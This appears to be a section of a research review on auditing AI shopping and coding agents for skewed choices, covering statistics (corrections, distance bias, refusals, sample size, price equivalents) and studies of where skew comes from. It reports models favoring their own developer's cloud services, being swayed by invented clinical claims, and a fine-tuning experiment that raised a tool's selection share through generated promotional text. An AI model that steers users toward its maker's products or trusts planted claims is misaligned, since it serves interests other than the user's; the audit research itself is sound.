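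*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested audit methods on datasets where the only real effects were ones the researchers had planted. Benjamini–Hochberg, which has the looser aim, detected more of the planted effects than Bonferroni did, but a much larger share of its findings were false. Two other published methods reported at least one effect in every dataset that had no real effects. Auditors can check their own methods in the same way, by running the whole analysis on two sets of identical prompts.

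Young and Matthews's larger study shows how the choice of correction can determine the main finding. It covered 24 combinations of model and settings, 58,080 responses and 1,386 comparisons between patients. Only 25 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, while five percent of 1,386 is about 69. The researchers caution against using 69 as a benchmark, because the comparisons share the same White male reference and the tests can produce only certain p-values. None of the 25 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction was applied across the whole study.

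When the researchers corrected only within each group of seven comparisons, six results survived. All six involved a higher pain rating for a Black patient or more frequent offers of an opioid. With 198 such groups and a 5 percent error rate per group, about ten groups would contain a false finding by chance alone. The six results fell in five groups, so chance could explain their number. Their common direction suggests a real but small shift. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 on a ten-point scale. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding before the experiment which comparisons belong together, so that an auditor can't pick the grouping that gives the preferred answer.

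Results that agree with one another may also have a single source. When only names indicated race and sex, Gemma 3 12B rated pain slightly higher for all seven other identities than for White men, but nearly all of the gap came from one of the two names used for White men. The other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's and only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Young and Matthews did not test this difference formally, but if Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, an unusual response to one name could have been mistaken for a bias against White men.

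### Distances in small samples

Total variation distance is the share of choices that would have to change to match the baseline. Unlike tests of direction, it is biased upward, because it can't be negative and so random errors never cancel out. An agent that chooses among five tools at random will almost never choose each exactly ten times in 50 runs, and every deviation adds to its distance from equal shares.

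For *k* equally likely options and *n* independent draws, the expected distance is approximately

√((k − 1) / (2πn))

For an agent with no preference among five options, the expected distance from the baseline is 0.11 after 50 draws and 0.036 after 500. An auditor who reports the 0.11 without this context would be claiming that 11 percent of choices are out of place, when the difference is only sampling error. With ten options and 50 draws, the expected distance rises to 0.17. If the baseline is another model's choices, it contains sampling error too, so two identical models with five options and 50 draws each will appear about 0.16 apart on average.

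This makes comparisons between models misleading when the samples differ in size. A neutral model with 50 runs will usually look more skewed than a slightly biased one with 500. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (2017), which studies a distance equal to twice the total variation, shows that the bias of an estimate can be on the order of √(S/n), where S is the number of options and n is the number of runs. At that rate, quadrupling the runs only halves the estimate's bias.

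Simulating a neutral agent is more reliable than subtracting the expected distance from the observed one, because the inflation being subtracted shrinks as the true skew grows. A computer makes 50 random choices among five options, calculates the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. About 4 percent of these samples have a distance of 0.20 or more, so an observed 0.20 would be moderately good evidence of skew, while 0.12 would be none. If the real data contain repeated runs of the same prompts, the simulation has to reproduce that clustering.

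### Dropping the runs without an answer

Every calculation so far assumes that each run ends in a decision. But agents sometimes refuse, ask questions or return text that the auditor's software can't read. Dropping these runs is safe only if they are unrelated to the attribute under study.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show how dropping refusals can hide a difference. They asked three models about people described as American or North Korean and as having various mental health conditions. In questions about everyday situations, such as renting out a room, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In questions about what to do, such as whether to help with housing, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused. Bias audits commonly remove refusals before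 analysis, which would have deleted this difference.

Keeping the refusals and scoring them like other answers didn't help. A polite refusal contains few hostile words, so it scored as clean on a word list for biased language. In the everyday situations, the North Korean answers scored 2.16 times as high as the American ones when refusals were left out. Adding the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, so the model appeared to treat North Koreans better because it refused them more often.

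A small software error could also have concealed much of the gap. The filter searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 Llama refusals that used a curved one, all of them concerning North Koreans. Before the researchers corrected this, the refusal rate for North Koreans in the second set of questions appeared to be 1.15 times the American rate, when it was 1.76 times.

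Runs that end without a choice can also create a difference. Suppose an agent would buy the cheaper of two flights in half of its runs for both a student and an executive. For the executive, it stops to ask a question in 30 of 100 runs, all of which would have ended with the cheaper flight. Among completed purchases, the cheaper flight's share is 50 percent for the student and 20 out of 70, or 29 percent, for the executive. The agent's preference between the flights is the same for both travelers, and only its tendency to ask differs.

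Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the results for completed answers. For a shopping agent, an auditor could record four outcomes: bought option A, bought option B, asked a question, and refused. If some answers fail for technical reasons, the auditor can test whether the failures depend on the attribute. Young and Matthews had 70 invalid answers out of 58,080, most of them from models that used up their output limit while reasoning. They shuffled the failures among patient identities within each case thousands of times and found that the real failures were spread no more unevenly across identities than the shuffled ones. With so few failures, the test could have detected only a large imbalance, but the failures could hardly have changed the overall results.

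### How many runs a five-point skew requires

An auditor should settle the number of runs before starting. Suppose the aim is to detect a badge that raises a lamp's chance of purchase by five percentage points. For McNemar's test, the standard formula for the number of pairs is

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − Δ²))² / Δ²

Δ is the difference to detect (0.05), and D is the expected flip rate. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false finding, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

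If the badge raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55, D is 0.50 and the auditor needs 1,566 pairs, or 3,132 runs. A more consistent agent requires fewer. With the 8.7 percent floor of Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, D would be about 0.09 and 280 pairs would be enough. The auditor has to estimate the floor from a pilot study, and a very small pilot can be misleading. Bellibatlu and colleagues' first attempt used only four cases and gave a floor of 13.6 percent, which would have raised the requirement to about 430 pairs.

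These figures assume a different task for every pair. If the auditor reuses tasks, the design effect increases the total. The table shows the requirement for D = 0.50 when the badge's effect varies somewhat between tasks (intraclass correlation of 0.05).

| Different tasks | Pairs per task | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,566 | 1 | 1,566 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 13 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 69 | 6,900 |
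| 50 | no number is enough | – |

Fifty tasks can provide at most as much information as 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 independent pairs, however often the auditor runs them. The audit becomes possible with 100 tasks and affordable with 200.

Testing 20 brands with a Bonferroni correction nearly doubles the number of pairs required, from 1,566 to about 2,980. If one run in ten ends without a purchase, independently of the badge, only 81 percent of pairs will be complete, so the auditor has to start with about 1,930 pairs to end up with 1,566.

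A study with too small a sample often finds no significant difference even when one exists. Young and Matthews found no significant difference in strong-opioid recommendations in their six-case study, but the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. To show that any skew was negligible, they used an equivalence test, which requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie within a margin chosen as negligible. In the larger study, which used 50 other cases and a margin of five percentage points, 170 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid passed the test, and the other 68 were inconclusive.

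## Measuring how strong a skew is

Showing that a cue affects an agent's choices doesn't show how strong the effect is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, when prices were equal, GPT-4o chose headphones with an added best-seller claim in all 144 trials. When the added sentence instead mentioned a printed serial number, GPT-4o chose those headphones almost as often. But when the researchers raised the price of the headphones with the added sentence, GPT-4o's preference disappeared at a premium of about 2 percent for the serial number and lasted to nearly 13 percent for the best-seller claim.

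The choice rate didn't show this difference because it can't exceed 100 percent. Once an agent picks the option with the cue nearly every time, a stronger cue can barely raise the rate.

### Percentage points, log-odds and money

Suppose a store sells two identical lamps for $50 each and puts a badge on one. An auditor could express the strength of the badge's effect in percentage points, log-odds or money. If the agent chooses the badged lamp with probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even split. The coefficients of a conditional logit are on this scale.

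The table compares three invented badges, which add 1, 4 and 8 to the log-odds. Each 1 percent on the lamp's price subtracts 0.5.

| Badge | Share at equal price (%) | Gain over an even split (points) | Log-odds | Premium that restores an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 73.1 | 23.1 | 1 | 2% ($1) |
| Medium | 98.2 | 48.2 | 4 | 8% ($4) |
| Strong | 99.97 | 49.97 | 8 | 16% ($8) |

The strong badge looks barely better than the medium one in percentage points, but it is twice as strong on the other two scales. Percentage points are still useful to a seller who wants to know how many sales a badge brings at current prices. They don't carry over well to other situations because the gain depends on the starting share. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a lamp's share from 50 to 73 percent, but from 95 to only 98 percent.

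Log-odds avoid that problem, but they depend on both an agent's preferences and how consistently it chooses. A second agent might weigh badges against prices in the same proportion but choose less randomly, so that every coefficient doubles. The badges would then add 2, 8 and 16 to the log-odds, but the premiums that cancel them would still be 2, 8 and 16 percent. Dividing each badge coefficient by the price coefficient removes the difference in consistency.

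*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) used this division to compare 28 models on choices between New York hotels. More capable models tended to have larger coefficients for both price and quality, which reflects more consistent choices, but the ratio of the two showed no such pattern. For a room at $250 a night, GPT-5.4's choices implied a value of $107 for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, compared with $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

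### Coefficients with no finite value

Log-odds are also hard to estimate for strong cues. In an audit of 144 runs, the strong badge would almost certainly win every run, and the medium badge would win every run in about 7 percent of such audits, so an auditor who sees 144 wins can't tell which badge produced them.

The statistical model also gives no finite estimate when an agent always chooses the option with the badge. Fitting the model means finding the coefficient that makes the observed choices most probable, and in this case a larger coefficient always fits better. Statisticians call this separation. A program may still print a number, but *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* warns that the number depends on when the program stops searching, and that the standard error grows toward infinity. This explains why Li and colleagues gave no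 estimate for two models that always chose GitHub tools with separate inputs, and why GPT-5.4 mini's coefficient of 16.23 had a confidence interval that included zero.

A common remedy is Firth's method, which penalizes extreme coefficients and, according to *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*, always gives a finite estimate. For a simple count of wins and losses, this means adding half a win and half a loss. The estimate for 144 wins out of 144 is then ln(144.5 / 0.5), or about 5.7, and for 1,000 out of 1,000 it is about 7.6. The agent behaved identically in both audits, so the difference comes from the number of runs, not the strength of the badge.

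The auditor could instead keep sampling until the badge loses. *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* found that this strategy performs adequately but is less efficient than Firth's method. The strong badge in the example loses only about once in 3,000 runs.

An auditor with access to a model's token scores doesn't need to sample its answers repeatedly. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses the difference between the scores for two answers as its outcome, which can keep rising after the choice rate has reached its maximum. This works for a model that answers with a single letter, but not for an agent that reasons at length before buying, because there is no single score to read.

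### Raising the price until the choice is even

A price equivalent is the price premium that cancels a cue's pull, so that the agent chooses the cued product half the time. Let S(g) be the share of choices that go to this product when it costs *g* percent more than its competitor. Then

price equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

*A Cue's Hidden Price* measured this with 12 matched pairs of products, six of headphones and six of coffee machines. In each trial, a model saw both products in a pair, one of which had a cue, and had to recommend the left or the right product. The cued product cost 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26 percent more than the other.

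At every premium, the cue appeared on each product equally often, and the cued product came first in half the trials. Each of the four arrangements ran six times, so one cue required 6 pairs × 8 premiums × 24 trials = 1,152 trials. The main audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials.

The premium that produces an even split usually falls between two tested prices, so the researchers drew a straight line between them. If an agent chose the cued product 64 percent of the time at a 12 percent premium and 34 percent at 18, the estimate would be

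12 + 6 × (64 − 50) / (64 − 34) = 14.8 percent

Some cues never produce a crossing. If the agent still prefers the cued product at the highest premium, the researchers report only that the price equivalent exceeds 26 percent. If the cue makes the agent less likely to choose the product even at equal prices, they report zero or less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose headphones with "Only a few left in stock" 19 percent of the time. The study did not test the discounts needed to measure how strongly the sentence deterred the model.

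Random variation can also make a curve touch 50 percent and rise again. The researchers ignore such touches and use the first price interval in which the share drops below half. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and the best-seller claim, this rule gives 9.8 percent, while the strict definition gives 6.0 percent.

### Differences hidden by the choice rate

When GPT-4o chose headphones, six cue conditions won at least 95 percent of trials at equal prices. Their price equivalents ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, or about $2 to $28 on $130 headphones. The table shows these six conditions and one cue that won less often.

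| Cue | Chosen at equal price (%) | Price equivalent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95 | 1.6 |
| Sentence about a serial number | 99 | 2.0 |
| Best seller with 10,000 customers, against a neutral sentence | at least 95 | 10.6 |
| Best seller with 10,000 customers | 100 | 12.9 |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 100 | 19.8 |
| Number one best seller with 100,000 customers | 100 | 21.4 |
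| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 72 | 22.3 |

The two measures can rank cues in opposite orders. The scarcity claim won more often than the sentence about buyers keeping the product, but its price equivalent was about one fourteenth as large. The comparison is imperfect because the second test put a sentence on both products.

GPT-4o's response to price helps explain the reversal. In the study's fits, each extra percent on a product's price lowered the log-odds of GPT-4o choosing it by about 1.1 when neither product had a cue, by 0.3 with the best-seller claim, and by only 0.1 with the sentence about keeping the product. That sentence seems to have worked more by weakening GPT-4o's response to price than by making the product more attractive at equal prices. A price equivalent combines these two effects, so it can't show which one is responsible.

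### Other ways to put a price on a cue

Allouah and colleagues calculated their premiums from the coefficients of a conditional logit. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.060 to a product's score, and the coefficient on the logarithm of price was −1.623. The premium that cancels the tag's effect is therefore exp(1.060 / 1.623) − 1, or 92 percent. The premium was 65 percent for GPT-4.1 and 138 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

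This method can estimate the price change equivalent to each attribute on a busy page with one experiment. But it assumes that the estimated response to price also holds for very large increases, and most of the random price changes in ACES were much smaller, so the 138 percent figure is largely an extrapolation. Raising the price directly requires a separate set of trials for each cue, but it shows the increase that offsets the cue without extrapolation.

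Chu and Hou instead matched the results of two experiments. In one, they added invented clinical evidence to the description of an unknown skincare brand, and the models recommended that brand over the real one 73 percent of the time. In the other, they made the unknown brand cheaper. By interpolating, they estimated that a 15.3 percent discount would have had the same effect as the invented evidence.

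Matching choice rates in this way runs into saturation again. The unknown brand was already chosen in about 67 percent of comparisons at the smallest discount, and larger discounts raised that rate only modestly. Because the curve is so flat, a small error in the 73 percent figure would change the estimated discount considerably.

### Models that barely respond to price

A cue's price equivalent depends on both the cue's effect and the agent's sensitivity to price. If a badge adds 2 to the log-odds of an option being chosen, its price equivalent is 4 percent for an agent whose log-odds fall by 0.5 with each 1 percent increase in price, and 40 percent for an agent whose log-odds fall by 0.05.

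To measure this sensitivity, the researchers offered each model two identical products without cues and made one more expensive. The table shows how often six models chose the pricier product at a 10 percent premium and how they responded to "Recommended by audio experts". A seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, nearly always chose the first option, which gives an even split at any price, so its sensitivity couldn't be measured.

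| Model | Chose pricier identical product (%) | Chose expert-recommended product at equal price (%) | Price equivalent of recommendation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 100 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 100 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 100 | 8.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 78 | 4.0 |
| Nova Micro | 44 | 89 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 75 | 1.6 |

Nova Micro barely responded to the size of a price difference. When one of two identical products cost 80 percent more, it still chose the pricier one 44 percent of the time. It also kept choosing the product with the best-seller claim at more than double the price, but because it was so insensitive to price, that result is a poor measure of the claim's strength.

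The recommendation's price equivalent for Nova Micro was 1.9 percent, but the confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 26 percent. When a model's choices stay close to an even split over a wide range of prices, small random changes can greatly shift the price at which the split is exactly even. Insensitivity to price can therefore make an estimate unreliable as well as large.

The researchers attribute Claude Sonnet 4.6's low price equivalent to its strong response to price. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B responded about as strongly and had much higher price equivalents. Claude also chose the recommended product less often at equal prices, so the recommendation probably influenced it less.

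The researchers publish each model's price equivalents for all the cues, to be read alongside its price sensitivity, rather than ranking the models by a single score. An average would depend on which cues the auditor included. Llama 3.3 70B had a price equivalent of 14.0 percent for the expert recommendation and zero for the sentence about buyers keeping the product, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1.6 percent for the recommendation and 7.6 percent for the sentence. Results such as "more than 110 percent" also can't be averaged.

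### When a higher price attracts the agent

The method assumes that a higher price makes a product less attractive, but an agent might take a higher price as a sign of quality. A premium would then deter the agent less, and the cue would seem stronger than it is. Kireyev found a pattern consistent with this in GPT-5.4 Nano, which preferred hotels in the second-cheapest tenth of the price range to those in the cheapest tenth, with other listed attributes held constant.

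Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* that several smaller models appeared to prefer higher prices for hotel rooms. The researchers excluded them because converting these models' preferences into money would have produced meaningless figures.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, no model chose the more expensive of two identical products more than half the time. This is only limited evidence that models didn't treat a higher price as a sign of quality in the main experiment. An agent has no reason to think the more expensive of two identical products is better, but the main experiment used differently named products, for which that inference is more plausible.

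### How precise the figures are

These results are less precise than the trial counts suggest, because each category has only six product pairs. GPT-4o's price equivalent for the best-seller claim ranged from 10.0 percent for one pair of headphones to more than 26 percent for another. The combined figure is 12.9 percent, with an interval of 10.9 to 17.1. The researchers calculated that interval by resampling the same six pairs, and they caution that it may be too narrow.

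The combined figure can also differ greatly from a typical pair's. Suppose an agent stops choosing the cued product on three of six pairs at a premium of 1 percent, but on the other three still chooses it 90 percent of the time until the premium reaches 20 percent. Just above 1 percent, the agent chooses the cued product 45 percent of the time on average, so the combined price equivalent is about 1 percent, even though it is much higher for half the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar gap with the best-seller claim, where the combined figure was 1.8 percent and the median across pairs was 10.0 percent.

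The wording of the request also affects the result. Across four versions with the same meaning, GPT-4o's price equivalent for the best-seller claim ranged from 10.2 to 17.7 percent, but the study's four popularity claims, from "A popular choice" to the number one best seller, kept the same order of strength in every version. Kireyev also found rankings more stable than amounts. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its value for a review point from $1,020 to $147, but the order of the tested models changed much less.

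### Influence without error

A large price equivalent doesn't prove that an agent made a mistake. If 10,000 customers really chose a pair of headphones, that is some evidence of quality, and a sensible shopper might pay extra for them. The 12.9 percent premium measures how much the seller's claim influenced GPT-4o. Whether that is too much depends on how informative the claim is, which the study did not measure.

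The sentence about a serial number is better evidence of an error, even though its premium was only 2.0 percent, because it gives the shopper no apparent reason to prefer the product. The same goes for the 22.3 percent premium for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", since the competing sentence stated the same return rate. Mentioning returns might suggest a problem with the product, but that seems a weak reason to pay a fifth more for the alternative. GPT-4o was, however, indifferent between "25%" and "1 in 4", and between ratings of 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10.

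An informative claim can still mislead if it is false. The researchers treated every sentence in their product descriptions as true, and the models could not check them. For example, Chu and Hou's invented clinical evidence led Gemini 3 Flash to recommend the unknown brand 99 percent of the time. The evidence would have been a good reason to choose the product if it had been real, so the fault was in accepting it without verification.

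## Whether skew comes from training data or from the interface

A price equivalent measures how strongly a cue affects an agent's choices, but it doesn't identify the cause. If a coding agent keeps choosing Google's services, the cause may be a large amount of text about Google in the model's training data, or it may be the prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent software. The source matters because it affects who can fix the skew. A marketplace can rewrite its tool descriptions, but it usually can't retrain the model.

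The argument that a skew comes from training data has three premises:

- The skew persists when the interface changes.
- It vanishes when the auditor hides the option's name.
- More exposure to the option in training produces it.

In their study of interchangeable tools, Blankenstein and colleagues gathered evidence on three premises, each of which held only in part. The first is that if a skew persists under a new layout, the old layout can't have been its only cause. The second is that hiding a product's name should cut the model off from what it has learned about the product, because that knowledge is tied to the name. The third is that if extra training text about a product raises its share of the model's choices, exposure in training can cause such a skew.

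### Ten groups of interchangeable tools

The researchers took real tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and sorted them into ten groups. Each group had five tools that do the same job, such as translating text or forecasting the weather. GPT-4 flagged tools that didn't belong, and the researchers refined the groups by hand. GPT-4 then wrote 100 requests per group that all five tools could handle. Each model received every request five times, with the list of tools rotated so that each tool came first once.

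Each model has two scores. The tool score is the total variation distance between the tools' shares and equal shares. The position score is the same distance for positions in the list. With five options, both range from 0 to 0.80. The table shows averages over the ten groups.

| Model | Tool score | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
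| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 |

The tool score may not measure only skew from training, and the position score may not measure only skew from the interface. The two scores therefore may not show that DeepSeek-V3.2 has mostly an interface problem and Qwen3 235B mostly a training problem.

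But the two scores trade off, because when position determines a choice, that choice can't reflect a preference between tools. Suppose an agent takes the first tool on the list in 60 percent of runs and its favorite tool in the other 40 percent. The favorite's share is then 52 percent, so the tool score is 0.32 and the position score is 0.48. If position had no effect on this agent, its tool score would be 0.80. DeepSeek's low tool score may therefore mean either that its preferences between tools are weak or that position often overrides them.

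The tool score also covers everything that moves with a tool when the list rotates, including its description and inputs. These are part of the interface because the agent reads them when choosing a tool. Rotating the list therefore isolates the effect of position but leaves the effects of training mixed with those of the rest of the interface.

### Changing the prompt and the list

The researchers changed several parts of the interface to see whether the skew persisted. When they shuffled the lists at random instead of rotating them, no tool's share of GPT-3.5's choices moved by more than about ten percentage points. Rewording the system prompt redistributed the choices modestly in some groups and radically in others, but GPT-3.5 still favored some tools over others under every wording.

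This supports a weaker claim than the premise requires. If tool A is chosen most often under one prompt and tool C under another, the agent is skewed both times, but which tool benefits depends on the prompt. Similarly, the position effects in ACES persisted when a plain data list replaced the page, but their pattern changed. To check whether the same skew persists, an auditor has to compare the shares tool by tool, because two quite different sets of choices can have equal scores.

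Persistence is also less convincing because none of the changes tested altered the tools' own descriptions, so a tool with an appealing description would have kept its advantage throughout. Most of the models also favored the same tools, which could reflect similar training data or the identical descriptions they were all given.

### Hiding the name

Blankenstein and colleagues also replaced every tool's name with 20 random characters and left the rest of its text unchanged. This shifted fewer choices, and shifted them less consistently, than changing the descriptions did. Scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their inputs shifted 45 percent of Gemini's choices on average, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34 percent. The swap reversed the two tools' popularity in one group but had almost no effect in another.

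Training data therefore doesn't explain most of this skew. It much better explains the result of Chu and Hou's skincare experiment, in which a real brand beat nine invented ones every time, even though their specifications were identical. This difference is plausible because a model has probably read far more about CeraVe than about any weather tool on RapidAPI.

The most revealing version scrambled both the tools' names and their descriptions. With so little information, a neutral agent would split its choices evenly, but Gemini's distance from equal shares rose to about 0.42 or 0.43, from 0.365 in the main experiment. Some details of the tools' inputs remained readable, and the form of the inputs can influence a choice by itself, as it did in the experiments on parameter schemas. With names and descriptions scrambled, the skew is very unlikely to come from training data about particular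 tools.

Even when hiding a name removes a skew, exposure to it in training is only one possible explanation. A tool called "Weather Forecast" matches a request about the weather whether or not it appeared in the training data. Blankenstein and colleagues report that similarity between the request and the tool's description was the best predictor of a tool's popularity. Their correlations are weak evidence, since only two of the 21 in their table have a p-value below 0.05 and neither survives a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The experiments that changed the descriptions are better evidence that wording matters.

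### Training a model on one tool

Testing the third premise requires an experiment on training. Blankenstein and colleagues chose a language-identification tool that Qwen3-8B almost never picked. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write documents, such as blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting checklists, that repeatedly mentioned the tool and its description. They then trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of this text and reran the original test.

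The tool's share rose from 0.6 percent to 12.2 percent after a third of the training, and ended at 12.8 percent, so more exposure can raise a tool's share about twentyfold. The final share was still below the 20 percent that an equal split among the five tools would give. The training reduced the skew against this tool but never created one in its favor, even though the text was almost entirely about it. Most of the gain came early, so further repetition might not have made the tool dominant.

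The experiment covered one tool, one group and one small model. The researchers report no comparison model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Such a model would show how much of the rise came from the tool's presence in the text and how much from further training of any kind.

A rougher check uses the tools' ages. Older tools have had more time to accumulate mentions on the web, so they should be more popular if exposure drove these choices. They were slightly less popular with all three models for which the study lists correlations, but none of the correlations is distinguishable from zero.

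### A preference learned without examples of the brand

Training can also create a preference without exposing the model to the product. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations. Many then use preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers where a judge has marked the better one. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared the effects of these stages on brand choices.

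Parikh first asked 102 models to name a brand, and also to recommend one and pick a favorite. For running shoes, they most often named Nike but most often picked Brooks. The brand named most often differed from the one picked most often in 26 of 42 product categories, and the picks were mostly smaller brands with a specialist following. If models simply favored the brands that appeared most in their training data, they would presumably have picked Nike too.

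The next step used three open models with public copies from each training stage. Each copy was asked which brand it would pick from the same short lists. Fine-tuning on example conversations changed little. Preference optimization made all three models more likely to choose the panel's pick over the better-known brand. The probability rose by 11 percentage points for Tulu 3 8B, by 16 for OLMo 3.1 32B and by 24 for OLMo 3 7B.

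The training data for that stage contained almost no relevant examples. A search of the 260,000 answer pairs used for OLMo 3 for recommendations in these categories found only three preferred answers that named the panel's pick first. Parikh suspects that the models learned the brand preferences of the model that rated their training answers. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu, and preference optimization moved Tulu's picks 8 points toward GPT-4o's brands (90 percent interval, 2 to 14). This test is approximate because Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers.

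Pretraining still mattered, because the original Tulu model already tended to complete a sentence of advice about browsers with Firefox and a sentence about well-known browsers with Chrome. The three open models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. In OLMo 3 7B, the model's written answers shifted only during later reinforcement learning, although its probabilities had shifted earlier.

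An auditor who searched the training data for mentions of Brooks could therefore find very few in the stage where the preference grew, and wrongly conclude that training did not cause it.

### Coding models and their developers' services

Generated code tends to rely on a few providers, but that alone doesn't show whether a model favors the company that made it. To test this, Catal and colleagues built VIBENCH, a set of 20 programming scenarios, such as text translation, file storage and messaging, for which several cloud providers offer comparable services.

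The researchers tested ten models tied to one of these providers and three without such ties: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast. They counted OpenAI's models as tied to Microsoft because the two companies are partners. A model's excess preference is the share of its code that uses the provider it is tied to, minus the average share for that provider among the three independent models. Google's services made up 47.0 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices in single answers and 28.2 percent of the independent models', so Gemini's excess preference was 18.8 percentage points.

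Six of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for their own provider in single answers. Two chose their own provider less often than the independent models did, Amazon's Nova-2 Lite by 13.8 points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.5 points.

The second result depends on the comparison group. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google in 23.8 percent of its code, less than Mistral's 33.7 percent but more than Grok's 18.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in a larger share of its code than any of the three independent models did.

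Catal and colleagues then had agents write whole projects of ten files, four of which matched the tasks from the single answers. Google's share in these four files was 71.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.2 percent for the independent models, which raised the excess preference to 39.2 points. All seven affiliated models tested this way favored their own providers.

### Listing the alternatives

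Some prompts listed documented services from several providers in random order and allowed the model to use others. If a model favors its own provider only because it fails to recall alternatives, the list should reduce that preference. The table shows each model's excess preference, in percentage points, for these prompts and for plain requests.

| Model | Single answer, plain request | Single answer, alternatives listed | Project, plain request | Project, alternatives listed |
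|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.9 | −3.5 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.7 | −10.7 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.0 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Nova Pro | 4.9 | 16.8 | 51.0 | 10.6 |

The list removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference in single answers but made no difference in projects. It increased Nova Pro's preference in single answers but removed most of it in projects. Whether a list reduces this skew therefore depends on both the model and the type of task.

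The table also shows that most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise from 18.8 to 39.2 points comes from the list of alternatives losing its effect. Moving from single answers to projects added 42.6 points when the prompt listed alternatives, but only 8.4 with a plain request. Working on a project may not be the only reason the list lost its effect, because the lists in the project prompts had shorter entries and also covered other files.

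The list of options also mattered, and a preference that looks deeply rooted under one prompt can almost disappear under another. In projects, the affiliated models that Catal and colleagues retested chose their own provider 67.3 percent of the time when it came first in the list and 30.2 percent when it came last. When the list left out their provider, the figure fell to 0.7 percent, although the prompt still allowed them to choose it.

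### Early choices in later files

Each project also included four later files for separate jobs, such as summarizing or translating messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file of 149 of the 197 projects. In the later files of those 149 projects, Google made up 90.3 percent of the provider choices. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.4 Mini and OpenAI was 79.3 percent.

Catal and colleagues think this could lead to lock-in, in which one early choice commits a whole project to a provider. The percentage alone doesn't establish this, because an agent that used Google in 90 percent of all files, regardless of its first choice, would produce the same result. The informative comparison is with later files in projects whose first file used a different provider.

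Staying with one provider can also be good engineering, since the project then needs only one account and one set of credentials. But a small skew in the first choice can then affect the rest of the project, and the user might have to replace five services to undo it.

To check whether the agent software caused the skew, the researchers repeated the projects with the OpenAI Agents SDK in place of OpenCode. Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess preference hardly changed, at 37.2 points. Nova Pro's preference under plain requests fell from 51.0 to 26.2 points, and Qwen 3.6 Plus's small overall preference of 3.3 points disappeared. DeepSeek V3.2 did not complete all its projects with the Agents SDK, so the baseline for these comparisons is less complete.

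### What the provider comparison leaves open

Comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the independent models can't show why it chooses Google more often. Gemini may have trained on more of Google's documentation. Its developers may have rewarded code that ran on their own systems, or wanted the model to promote Google's products. Any of these could produce the same score. Catal and colleagues list unknown training data as a possible confounder and state that their results are not evidence of intent.

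Skew may also come from the information a model has about its own identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to pair positive and negative words with either their own name or a competitor's. GPT-4o's answers favored its own name at least 90 percent of the time on the ChatGPT website, but only 51 to 53 percent of the time through the programming interface that developers use.

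The website's standing instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, but the programming interface had no such line. When the researchers added one, the preference returned. When the line named a competitor instead, GPT-4o favored the competitor almost every time. The line also changed its preference between companies. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google in 98 percent of answers when told it was ChatGPT and in 10 percent when told it was Gemini.

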